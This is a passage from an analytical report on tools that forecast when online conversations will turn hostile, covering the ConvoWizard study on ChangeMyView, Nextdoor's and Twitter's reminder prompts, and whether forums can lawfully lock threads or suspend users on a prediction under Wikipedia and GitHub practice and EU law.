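| Remembered seeing the box change | 38 of 47 | 35 of 47 |
| Found it at least somewhat useful | 30 of 38 | 27 of 35 |
| It helped them avoid a fight | 19 of 38 | 19 of 35 |
| It affected whether they posted | 20 of 38 | 21 of 35 |
| It affected what they wrote | 26 of 38 | 25 of 35 |
| Judged tension at least as well as they did | 25 of 47 | 32 of 47 |
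| Gave false alarms at least sometimes | 29 of 47 | 29 of 47 |
| Gave false alarms often or very often | 8 of 47 | 9 of 47 |

In the paper's main text, Chang and colleagues mostly report the answers about draft feedback. For example, they write that 54.3% of participants felt the warnings had kept them out of a fight. This is 19 of the 35 people who had noticed the box change, or 40% of everyone who took the survey. Nineteen people also said the feedback had stopped them from posting something they might have regretted. Nobody can check these answers, because the fights never happened and the comments were never posted.

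Participants thought less of the thread warning, which forecasts from other people's comments, than of the draft feedback. Of the 47 participants, 9 thought the thread warning judged tension better than they did, and 22 thought it was worse. For the draft feedback, the figures were 9 and 15. When asked which box was more helpful, 18 chose the draft feedback and 7 the thread warning. Participants may find it easier to judge an argument between other people than to notice how their own words sound.

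### How common were the false alarms?

The paper describes false alarms as a common issue for 61.7% of participants, and Kim and colleagues repeat the figure as 62% to show why forecasters should sometimes wait. The figure counts the 29 people who said that harmless drafts set off a warning at least "sometimes". Of these, 20 chose "sometimes" and nine chose "often" or "very often". Fewer people, 16, reported missed tension at least sometimes.

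The answers measure how often people disagreed with the tool, which isn't the same as a false positive rate, because someone who is sure that their own reply is harmless may be wrong. But one participant's complaint that the tool "seemed to say everything was in danger of tension" is consistent with CRAFT's original test, in which it flagged about half of the civil ChangeMyView conversations.

Inconsistent feedback bothered participants about as much. Twenty-nine said that a trivial change to a draft at least sometimes changed the feedback. One began to ignore the draft box because it "flipflopped regularly", and thought they had probably ignored it even when it would have helped. Others complained that quoting someone else's hostile words triggered a warning, and that discussions about a particular slur were always marked red.

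Nearly half of the participants (23 of 47) wanted the tool to explain why it had flagged a comment. Without an explanation, a user can only keep changing words until the color improves. Even so, 30 of the 47 thought that wide use of the tool would improve discussion on ChangeMyView, 16 expected little or no effect, and one expected harm.

### Drafts with the warnings on and off

In the experiment, the researchers could check some of these reports against what people typed. The table separates replies in threads that CRAFT classified as tense from replies in calm threads.

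| Measure | Tense, off | Tense, on | Calm, off | Calm, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time (seconds) | 174.2 | 189.5 | 124.3 | 133.4 |
| Correlation of draft risk with time | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Replies that count as formal | 81.8% | 87.1% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| Sentences that are questions | 15.3% | 20.4% | 11.6% | 14.3% |

In tense threads, participants spent 15 seconds (9%) longer on a reply when the feedback was on, a statistically significant difference. The replies themselves weren't significantly longer. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that people were thinking about the tension, as several said they had. Some of the extra time may have gone into reading the messages and watching the colors change.

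Drafting time also rose in calm threads, by 9 seconds or 7%. That increase wasn't significant, and Chang and colleagues treat it as no change, which supports their view that people were responding to warnings. But the two increases are so similar that the experiment can't show the effect was limited to tense threads. Calm threads are also an imperfect comparison, because the tool is designed to show a red warning there too when a draft raises the score.

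The second row shows whether the draft's risk score tended to rise or fall as people wrote. A correlation of +1 would mean the score always rose, and −1 that it always fell. In tense threads, the score rose slightly over time without feedback and fell slightly with feedback. Both correlations are tiny, and time accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the ranking of the scores.

In calm threads, the pattern was reversed. Scores fell over time in both conditions, but less consistently with the feedback on. Chang and colleagues don't discuss this result. If feedback steadily improved people's drafts, we would expect it to strengthen the downward trend in calm threads too, or at least not weaken it.

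Statistical significance also means less here than usual. If all 14 people contributed, each wrote about 24 pairs of replies on average, and replies by one person resemble each other. Snapshots of a single draft, taken five seconds apart, resemble each other even more. A test that treats these replies or snapshots as independent will too easily give significant results. The researchers present the findings as trends to guide larger studies.

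### When the same model advises and grades

The researchers used CRAFT both to warn participants about risky drafts and to judge whether the drafts had become less risky. A participant who kept rewording a reply "until it stopped showing up orange" would count as a success even if the final version annoyed its reader as much as the first would have.

Another participant had learned to avoid certain words, such as "you", without changing the substance of the message. In the 2018 Wikipedia study, "you" was a warning sign, but it may only reflect irritation. If so, removing the word keeps the model from detecting the irritation, though the other person may still notice it.

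The measures of formality and questions don't use CRAFT, so they avoid this circularity. In tense threads, significantly more replies counted as formal when the feedback was on, and significantly more sentences were questions. The formality score compares how often a text uses nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles with how often it uses pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. The difference in formality was significant only when the researchers classified replies as formal or informal, not when they compared the scores themselves.

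The researchers counted question marks, so "What would change your mind?" and "Can you even read?" had equal weight. An increase in questions could therefore mean more curiosity about the other person's view or more hostility. On Wikipedia, direct questions were a warning sign that a conversation would turn uncivil.

Researchers could get better measures by asking people who don't know which drafts received feedback to rate how hostile the drafts sound, and by counting how many of the threads later had a comment removed under Rule 2. Chang and colleagues leave downstream effects to future work, so it remains unknown whether ConvoWizard prevented any attacks.

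### Safeguards in the wording and the sign-up

The warnings mention only "tension" in the conversation. The researchers avoided wording that told users whether to post or suggested that somebody was to blame, and they had testers check the messages for such wording over several rounds. In the setup instructions, they repeatedly reminded participants that the tool was an early prototype and would make mistakes.

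This wording fits the limits of the forecast, since the risk score doesn't show who is at fault or what to do. But it gives users little help, and 14 of the 47 participants asked for more concrete suggestions. Red and green also aren't neutral, since a user who sees red after typing a sentence may well take it as an instruction to delete the sentence.

The second safeguard was to control who could use the tool. A troll could use the feedback on drafts to try out insults and post the one that got the deepest red. Someone like Ana, the invented editor who politely repeats her request, could use it to make her comments look even more harmless. ConvoWizard therefore required a personal login, which the researchers issued only after checking that the person had a history on ChangeMyView. They did this to exclude fake accounts and outsiders who had come to disrupt the forum.

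Such a check stops people who create an account for the purpose, but not established members who enjoy arguing. One participant, who used Reddit partly "to vent/argue" and wasn't trying to stay civil, almost always knew when a conversation was getting uncivil and usually posted anyway, although the warnings occasionally worked. A history requirement would also exclude newcomers, who know the least about the forum's customs and might benefit most from the warnings.

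The third safeguard was to involve the community. ChangeMyView's moderators agreed to the study as a group and helped write a public notice, which they pinned to the top of the forum. Any member, including those not taking part, could ask questions or object there. The moderators passed new concerns on to the researchers and posted the replies.

Chang and colleagues suggest that if ConvoWizard were released publicly, moderators could decide whether it suits their forum and who may use it. Moderators would need the developer's cooperation, because ConvoWizard is a browser extension that runs on the user's own computer and doesn't need access to a Reddit account. If someone built a copy without these limits, moderators probably couldn't tell who was using it.

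### Arguments that people soften or drop

Just over half of those who noticed the thread warning said it had affected whether they posted a reply, and three in five said the same of the draft feedback. The researchers didn't ask what people would have written, so the answers don't distinguish between withheld insults, which the researchers hoped for, and withheld legitimate objections, which would be a loss.

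The participant who reworded replies until the orange went away later thought most of them had become "too wishy-washy to change anyone's view". Apparently the same person wrote in another answer that the edited posts were less likely to earn a delta, which ChangeMyView users award to someone who has changed their mind. Removing all tension from a reply on a debate forum may also keep it from making its point.

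Chang and colleagues warn that such a tool could discourage disagreement altogether or police its tone, which could silence some groups more than others. The complaint about the slur shows how this might happen. People who want to discuss a word used against them would see a red warning whatever they wrote. Similarly, if the model misread a dialect, people who write in it would see a warning every five seconds that their normal way of writing causes trouble.

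Warnings could also change who takes part. In the survey, 29 people said they were less willing to join a discussion that seemed likely to turn uncivil, and only two were more willing. Suppose 100 people are about to reply in a tense thread and 10 of them are quarrelsome. If a warning makes 30 of the other 90 leave, the share of replies from quarrelsome users rises from 10% to about 14%. The thread could become less pleasant even if nobody writes anything worse than they would have without the warning.

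The experiment could have provided some evidence on this, because the software tracked each reply until the user posted or cancelled it. But the paper doesn't compare how often people cancelled replies with the feedback on and off.

### The drafts that stay on the server

To give feedback, ConvoWizard sends every version of a draft to the researchers' server, which stores the text with the time and the risk score. A reply that takes three minutes to write leaves about 36 copies. The server also stores drafts that the user abandons, and during the experiment it logged drafts even when the feedback was off.

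The participants had joined a study, and the researchers needed the early versions to see how people revised them. Still, these records are unusually sensitive. People often type an angry sentence to vent and then delete it, and the log keeps that sentence next to a score for how hostile the conversation looked. If the log leaked, users could be blamed for insults they decided not to post.

A public version wouldn't need such an archive. The server could delete each draft as soon as it had calculated the score, or the model could run on the user's computer so that the draft never left it. A developer who wanted to study revisions could ask users for separate permission. The tool would also need to show users clearly when it is processing their text, since a blank or neutral box can make it look inactive.

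### People who never installed the tool

Most of the people who received replies from participants had presumably not signed up for the study. ConvoWizard sent their public comments to the server for scoring, and its output influenced how participants answered them. They couldn't see the score or correct a mistake. The pinned notice gave them a chance to find out about the study, but the paper describes no way for them to keep their conversations out of it.

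People who received replies from participants shown the warnings may have benefited, if those replies were more thoughtful. But a false alarm could harm them without their knowing. A participant who sees a red box may read hostility into an innocent question or decide not to answer it. If CRAFT gave high scores to one group's way of writing, members of that group would get fewer or more guarded replies without learning why.

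Of the 47 participants, 40 said the thread warning never or rarely seemed biased. This isn't very reassuring, because small biases add up over many conversations. The people affected by any bias would be better placed to judge, but the survey didn't include them.

Chang and colleagues argue that the whole community bears the risk, so they asked its moderators for consent. Moderators can speak for a forum on many matters, but their agreement isn't the same as each user's consent. A public notice may be enough for a warning that only its reader sees. A site would need stronger grounds to use the same scores in ways that other users can't avoid.

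### Nextdoor's reminder

Kim and colleagues write that forecasting has reached real products, and cite "Li, 2022", a post by Cathleen Li on Nextdoor's engineering blog titled *Using Predictive Technology to Foster Constructive Conversations* and dated May 3, 2022. They must mean the Constructive Conversations Reminder, which Nextdoor announced the same day. This pop-up appears before someone comments in a thread that the company's model predicts will become heated.

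Nextdoor's *Transparency Report 2022* (2023) shows the reminder, which has the heading "You can set the tone" and a single button, "Got it". The reminder asks users to find common ground, to challenge "the idea, not the person" and to suggest clear actions that neighbors can take.

Unlike ConvoWizard, the reminder tells people how to behave. It also gives no feedback on drafts, so a troll can't use it to tune an insult. The wording doesn't mention that a model flagged the thread. This avoids labeling the other participants as hostile, but a user who gets the reminder by mistake may not realize there was a prediction to disagree with.

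Nextdoor said in its announcement that the reminder "reduces negative responses", but neither the announcement nor the 2022 report gives a figure. The report does give results for two other prompts. Users who saw the Kindness Reminder, which reacts to offensive language in a draft, edited or withheld their post 36% of the time. For a reminder about civility during the 2022 US midterm elections, the figure was nearly 30%.

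Neither percentage measures how well forecasting works. The Kindness Reminder detects offensive wording and makes no forecast. The election reminder may have combined detection and forecasting, since Engadget's *Nextdoor is trying to prevent neighbors from arguing about the midterms* quotes the company as saying the reminder would appear when hurtful language was "detected or anticipated via predictive technology". The percentages also have no comparison group. Some people would have edited or dropped their posts without a reminder, and an edit doesn't necessarily make a post kinder.

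Calculating such figures also raises a privacy question about drafts, because a company has to record that somebody wrote a post, saw a reminder and then changed or abandoned the text. Nextdoor doesn't say in the report whether it keeps the original wording.

It is unclear whether Nextdoor still runs the Constructive Conversations Reminder. Its *Transparency Report 2023* (2024) no longer mentions the reminder by name, but describes using machine learning to "anticipate" violations and then slow people down. Most of the report's results concern a new version of the Kindness Reminder, which uses generative AI to suggest friendlier wording. Of the people who saw a suggestion, 26% accepted it. The company also credits the old and new versions together with a 15% reduction in rule-breaking content, but doesn't explain how it measured this.

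A suggested rewrite gives users the concrete help some ConvoWizard participants wanted, but it puts more pressure on them to write in a style the company prefers. Before the launch, Nextdoor tested whether the model preserved local ways of speaking. Only 0.16% of the people who saw the AI version reported a problem, such as a changed meaning or a tone that wasn't theirs. Most people who dislike a suggestion probably ignore it, so the share who had a problem could be much higher.

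The 2023 report also suggests that a reminder for everyone in a heated thread will often reach the wrong people. Less than half a percent of Nextdoor's users wrote nearly 60% of the content it removed. Those users also posted plenty of useful content that nobody reported, so the company introduced separate tips for people whose posts it had removed before. That approach relies on what users have already posted, so it needs no forecast.

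### Twitter's test of prompts on offensive drafts

The best evidence on prompts comes from a much larger experiment on Twitter, reported in *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021). It ran from February to April 2021 and included 219,052 users. When someone in the treatment group was about to post a reply that a model classified as offensive, Twitter prompted them to reconsider. The control group saw no prompts.

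Users in the treatment group posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, and the total number of replies didn't change significantly. This result is more trustworthy than Nextdoor's percentages because the control group shows what people would have done without the prompt.

Twitter's system detected offensive language in drafts rather than forecasting it, and prompted users just before they posted. It therefore interrupted only people whose drafts were offensive or were mistaken for offensive. A forecast warning also interrupts people who have written nothing yet and who might have calmed the discussion down. So the finding that Twitter users didn't reply less can't be carried over to ConvoWizard or to Nextdoor's reminder for heated threads.

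The size of the effect still helps to estimate how large a study of forecast warnings would need to be. Suppose that 5% of replies in tense threads contain an attack (an invented figure) and that a warning reduces this by 6.4%, as on Twitter. Researchers would need about 70,000 replies with the warning and 70,000 without it for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. ConvoWizard's experiment compared 334 with 334. Only a large platform could run such a test on its own users, and Nextdoor may already have the data.

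Katsaros and colleagues also found that users who had seen a prompt later wrote fewer offensive tweets. Forecast warnings might not have such a lasting effect. Chang and colleagues note that people may start to ignore a prompt they see all the time. They hoped forecasting would help, because a tool that warns people only in tense threads interrupts them less often than one that appears before every reply. But this works only if false alarms are rare. On a forum where few conversations derail, most warnings will be false alarms, and people may learn to ignore them.

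## Closing threads and punishing users before a rule is broken

If a site locks threads because of a forecast, each false alarm stops everyone in the conversation from replying, whereas a user can ignore a mistaken warning and post anyway. Wikipedia doesn't allow sanctions for offenses that haven't happened. GitHub lets maintainers lock heated discussions, and *How heated is it?* (Ferreira, Adams and Cheng, 2022) found no visible uncivil comment in a third of the threads that maintainers had locked for that reason. European law requires platforms to keep restrictions on users proportionate and to explain them, which is hard to do when the only reason is a prediction.

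### A forum that locks threads automatically

Suppose a town's online forum uses a forecaster that locks any thread with a risk score above a strict threshold of 0.90. It locks 40% of the threads that would end in an attack and 2% of those that would stay civil. (Both figures are invented, and the 2% is far better than Gemma2's false-positive rate of 34% on ChangeMyView.) The forum has 10,000 threads a year, and without locks 1% of them would end in an attack.

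| | Would end in an attack | Would stay civil |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | 40 | 198 |
| Left open | 60 | 9,702 |

The software closes about five civil threads for each attack it prevents. In one of them, Leila asks why the council lets the church ring its bells every morning but refused the mosque permission for a weekly call to prayer. Three people reply that the bells are traditional. She writes, "That isn't an answer. Why does tradition get an exemption?" The software then raises the thread's score to 0.91 and closes it.

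Leila has broken no rule, and a councillor who knows the answer can no longer post it. Later readers may assume that somebody misbehaved. Ferreira and colleagues similarly worry that when GitHub projects lock most of their threads, newcomers might conclude that the community is uncivil. Schluger and colleagues say the worst case for a false positive is closing a perfectly civil conversation before it has a chance to progress.

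In Kim and colleagues' tests on ChangeMyView, the risk score fell after more than half of the alerts. Locking those threads at the alert would have left them at their most tense and prevented the calmer replies that followed.

Suspending people would be even harder to defend than locking threads. If each of the 238 locked threads had five different participants and the forum suspended them all for a day, it would suspend 1,190 people. Assuming one attacker in each thread where an attack would have happened, only 40 of those people would have gone on to attack anyone, and even they would not have broken a rule when their suspensions began.

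### Avoided subjects and minority views

Users can obey a rule against insults by not insulting people, but they can't be sure of keeping a risk score below 0.90, because the score depends on what other people write and on patterns that users can't see. This uncertainty can produce a chilling effect, in which people avoid saying things they are allowed to say because they fear the consequences. Schluger and colleagues warn that frequent mistaken interventions could have such an effect.

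On this forum, the software would probably lock mostly threads about a few contested subjects. If it locked 20% of civil threads about religion or policing, a resident who started ten such threads would have an 89% chance of having at least one locked. Many residents might stop raising these subjects. The owner would then see fewer tense threads and might conclude that the locks were working.

People with minority views would be especially likely to have their threads locked. Leila is arguing with several people at once, so her threads contain more objections than threads in which most people agree. If the forecaster also misjudges her dialect, even more of her threads will be locked. A lock also favors people who are content with the status quo. Leila needed the discussion to change the council's decision, which stands when the thread is locked.

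Locks also give people a way to shut down discussions they dislike. A resident who wants to protect the council from criticism could get Leila's thread locked without breaking a rule, by posting curt, sarcastic replies until the score passes 0.90. Under reactive moderation, the same resident might provoke an insult, but a moderator could remove it and let the discussion continue.

### Why the forum can't check its own locks

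At the end of the year, the owner's records show 238 locked threads and no later attacks in any of them. They would show no attacks even if the forecaster had picked threads at random, because nobody can post in a locked thread. The owner therefore can't use the records to tell the 40 threads in which a lock prevented an attack from the other 198.

The total number of attacks on the forum is more informative, but it could fall because residents have stopped discussing religion, or stay the same because they have moved their quarrels to new threads.

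The missing outcomes cause further trouble if the owner retrains the forecaster on the forum's own threads. There are three ways to treat the locked ones:

- If the owner labels them civil, the new model learns that real warning signs are harmless.
- If the owner labels them as derailments, 198 of the 238 labels are wrong, and the model becomes more confident in its mistakes.
- If the owner leaves them out, the model learns almost nothing new about high-risk threads, which are the ones it most needs to judge correctly.

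### Does the harm of waiting justify a lock?

Schluger and colleagues point out that waiting for an attack also does harm. Attacks can silence people, as locking a thread can. Imran and colleagues cite a 2024 GitHub survey in which 64% of developers had experienced or witnessed negative interactions, and 21% said such interactions had led them to stop contributing.

This is a good reason not to assume that doing nothing is safe. But it supports prevention in general, and the owner could post a reminder or ask a moderator to watch the thread instead of locking it.

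To compare a lock with a reminder, let *p* be the chance that a flagged thread would end in an attack and *e* the share of attacks that a reminder would prevent. Let *A* be the harm of an attack and *C* the harm of closing a civil thread. If the reminder itself does no harm, a lock is better only if

*p*(1 − *e*)*A* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

The left side is the harm from attacks that a lock would prevent but a reminder would not, and the right side is the harm from closing civil threads. If a reminder prevents one attack in five (an invented figure), reminders would stop 8 of the 40 attacks in the flagged threads. Locks would stop the other 32 as well, but they would also close 198 civil discussions. The table shows how the comparison depends on the forecaster's precision.

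| Precision | A lock is better only if an attack is worse than closing a civil thread by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2% | 61 |
| 17% (this forum) | 6 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.14 |

If the chance of an attack is 17%, locking a thread to prevent an ordinary insult is hard to justify. Locking would be easier to justify if the attack were at least six times as bad as closing the discussion, which could well be true of a threat of violence or a post that reveals someone's home address. But the forecasters tested so far predict whether there will be an attack, not how serious it will be, so the owner couldn't use them to lock only the threads where the worst attacks are likely.

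The calculation also overstates the benefit of locking a thread, because it counts an attack as equally harmful however long it stays up. If a moderator is watching the thread because of an alert and removes an insult within five minutes, few people will have seen it. The case for a lock is strongest when no moderator will be available for hours and there is a specific reason to expect a severe attack.

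### Wikipedia requires an actual offense

According to Schluger and colleagues, Wikipedia's administrators may impose sanctions only in response to a tangible offense. In 2024, Wikipedia's blocking policy likewise ruled out a block "if there is no current conduct issue of concern".

An administrator has to base a block on something the user has done, such as harassment or persistent personal attacks, even though the policy describes blocks as preventive and lists imminent damage among the things they should prevent. Only then does the administrator predict how likely the user is to do it again and decide how long the block should last. A derailment forecast is a prediction made without any such conduct.

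The same policy advises against "cool-down" blocks, which are meant only to calm an angry user, because they often make the user angrier. Suspending people because a thread looks tense could backfire in the same way.

A risk score would also be poor evidence for a block. Administrators must give a clear and specific reason for blocking someone, other administrators must be able to review the evidence, and the blocked user can appeal. An administrator who relied on a score from a private website, such as the password-protected prototype, would still need to point to something the user had written.

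The closest Wikipedia equivalent of locking a thread is page protection, which limits who can edit a page. Wikipedia's protection policy generally forbids protecting a page solely as a precaution. One exception is the article featured on the Main Page each day, which administrators typically protect against edits by new and unregistered users from the day before it appears until the day after. This protection is also based on a prediction, presumably that prominent articles attract vandals. But it depends on where the article appears, not on what anyone has said about it, and editors can know in advance when it will start and end.

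Wikipedia sometimes restricts people without finding them at fault. Its banning policy describes a "no-fault" two-way interaction ban, which keeps two editors apart to stop their dispute from causing further distress. Administrators don't have to decide who was right, but the dispute must already exist.

### GitHub's "too heated" locks

Maintainers on GitHub have more freedom. They can lock a discussion temporarily or permanently "to defuse a heated interaction", according to GitHub's *Locking conversations*. Under this guidance, a lock is appropriate when the whole conversation is unconstructive or violates the community's rules. Maintainers can give a public reason, such as "too heated", but they don't have to. Outsiders can't see who locked the thread. People with write access can keep commenting, so a maintainer who is arguing with a user can lock the thread and then post a reply the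 user can't answer there.

Ferreira and colleagues read the 5,511 visible comments in all 205 discussions that 79 projects had locked as too heated. They classified a discussion as uncivil if even one sentence had an unnecessarily disrespectful tone. By this standard, 138 discussions were uncivil and 67 (33%) were not. Of those 67, 45 were purely technical, and the other 22 had comments that expressed some mood or attitude without being disrespectful. Overall, only 8.8% of comments were uncivil.

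The researchers suspect that maintainers locked the 67 discussions to stop them from becoming heated. If so, these are real examples of threads closed because of a forecast, though one made by a person. But maintainers may instead have hidden or deleted uncivil comments, which the researchers then couldn't read. Some maintainers may also have picked the wrong reason from the menu or used a lock just to end a discussion. In one Kubernetes thread, the explanation for the lock was that the project had decided to keep its current naming.

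Maintainers explicitly mentioned bad behavior in only 52 of the 205 cases. In 70 others, the researchers could find no explanation, and 28 of those threads contained nothing uncivil. The 67 threads are therefore an upper limit on how many civil discussions in this sample maintainers closed as a precaution. As with the town forum's records, nobody can tell how many of these conversations would have turned hostile, because the locks ended them.

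Automatic locking is already common on GitHub. Bots made about 62% of the locks in these projects, often because a thread had been inactive. Locking an inactive thread by mistake usually does little harm, because nobody is talking in it, but locking based on a forecast would close threads while people were still trying to reply.

### What European law requires

If the town is in the European Union, the forum's owner has to comply with the *Digital Services Act* (2022), which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries. Article 14 requires providers to describe in their terms how they restrict what users post, including any use of algorithms. An owner who locks threads because of a forecast therefore has to disclose the practice in the forum's terms.

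Article 14 also requires providers to enforce their restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to the rights of everyone involved, including freedom of expression. This doesn't rule out prevention, because people who might be attacked have rights too. But a restriction is hard to call proportionate if a milder measure would work, and in most tense threads a reminder or a moderator watching the conversation would probably be enough.

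Fundamental rights mainly bind governments, so it is unclear how far they bind the owner of a private forum. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* concludes that Article 14 could, in principle, give these rights "indirect horizontal effect", provided it is applied in line with European and international human rights standards. Courts would then take the rights into account when interpreting the relationship between a platform and its users.

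Two further articles give users procedural rights. Article 17 requires a provider that restricts a user to send a statement of reasons that includes the facts behind the decision, the term the provider relies on, any use of automated tools and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't rely on software alone to make them. Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20, so a town forum might not need a complaints system.

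### Can a predicted breach violate a forum's terms?

Articles 17 and 20 of the Digital Services Act apply when a provider restricts someone because information they provided is illegal or incompatible with the provider's terms. In Leila's thread, every comment complies with the terms, and the predicted breach is in a comment that nobody has written. The Act doesn't address this situation, so whether the articles apply is open to interpretation.

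On the most natural reading, a predicted comment isn't information that a user has provided, so it can't be incompatible with the terms, and the owner would have no breach to cite. But Leila might have fewer rights than someone who had posted an insult, because the duties to give reasons and handle complaints depend on an alleged breach. A court might avoid this result by interpreting those duties more broadly.

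The owner could try to solve the problem by adding a term that lets the forum lock any thread with a risk score above 0.90. Leila's thread would then conflict with the terms even though nobody in it had been abusive. But the lock would still have to be proportionate, and Article 17 would require the owner to explain why the content was incompatible with the term. Saying that the software scored the thread 0.91 would only repeat the rule.

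It is also unclear whether Article 17 covers locks. It lists restrictions on the visibility of particular content and suspensions of payments, accounts, or all or part of the service. A locked thread stays visible, but preventing replies arguably suspends part of the service. Article 17 does list account suspensions, so the only doubt about those is whether a predicted breach is enough for it to apply.

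The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may set a further limit. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

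Locking a single thread on a town forum probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply. A long suspension might be, especially if the user needed the account for work. The article could still apply even if a moderator approves every suspension. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a moderator who always follows the forecaster, although the forecaster scores a conversation rather than a person.

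In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make automated suspensions easier for a platform to defend, so the platform's owner would need to check which wording is in force.

### Testing a lock and challenging it

Before locking any threads, the owner could run the forecaster silently and record which ones it would have locked. Those threads would stay open, so the owner could count how many turned uncivil.

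Users might change how they write after the launch, so the owner would have to keep checking what share of alerts are correct. One way is to leave a random half of the flagged threads open while moderators remove attacks as usual. On this forum, that would be 119 threads a year. Estimating the share to within five percentage points would take about 215 open threads, or nearly two years.

Testing whether locks help is harder. Nobody can post an attack in a locked thread, so the owner would have to count attacks by its participants anywhere on the forum over, say, the following week. The owner should also check whether those participants kept posting and still discussed the subject.

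Another comparison could show whether a reminder would be enough. If the reminder prevented one attack in five, the owner would need about 1,800 flagged threads with it and 1,800 without it to detect the effect. This forum would take 15 years to collect that many, so only a large platform or a group of forums could run the test.

A time limit would reduce the harm of a mistaken lock. GitHub's *Introducing temporary interaction limits* describes a 2017 feature that let maintainers restrict who could comment in a project for 24 hours. Such a pause may not calm anyone. WP Tavern's *GitHub introduces temporary interaction limits to promote healthier discussions* quotes Kris Siegel, an engineer at PlayStation, who expected people to come back after 24 hours with "very long, impossible-to-follow responses". On a fast-moving forum, a day may also be long enough for everyone to lose interest, so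 a pause of an hour or two would be safer. Once the thread reopened, the owner could see what happened, although the pause might have changed the outcome.

Users also need to be told honestly why a thread was locked. The label "too heated" implies that somebody misbehaved. A better notice would say that software had predicted trouble but nobody had broken a rule. It would also say when the thread would reopen and how to ask a moderator to reopen it sooner. Imran and colleagues suggest adding a "derailment" tag to GitHub's existing moderation labels to help moderators review threads. If other users could see the tag, it would need to make clear that the derailment was only a prediction.

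An appeal to a human moderator is useful only if the user can win it. Leila can't prove that her thread would have stayed civil, so the moderator should ask whether any existing comment breaks a rule, and reopen the thread if none does. Almost every appeal against a lock based only on a forecast would then succeed, and the lock would usually last only until somebody objected.
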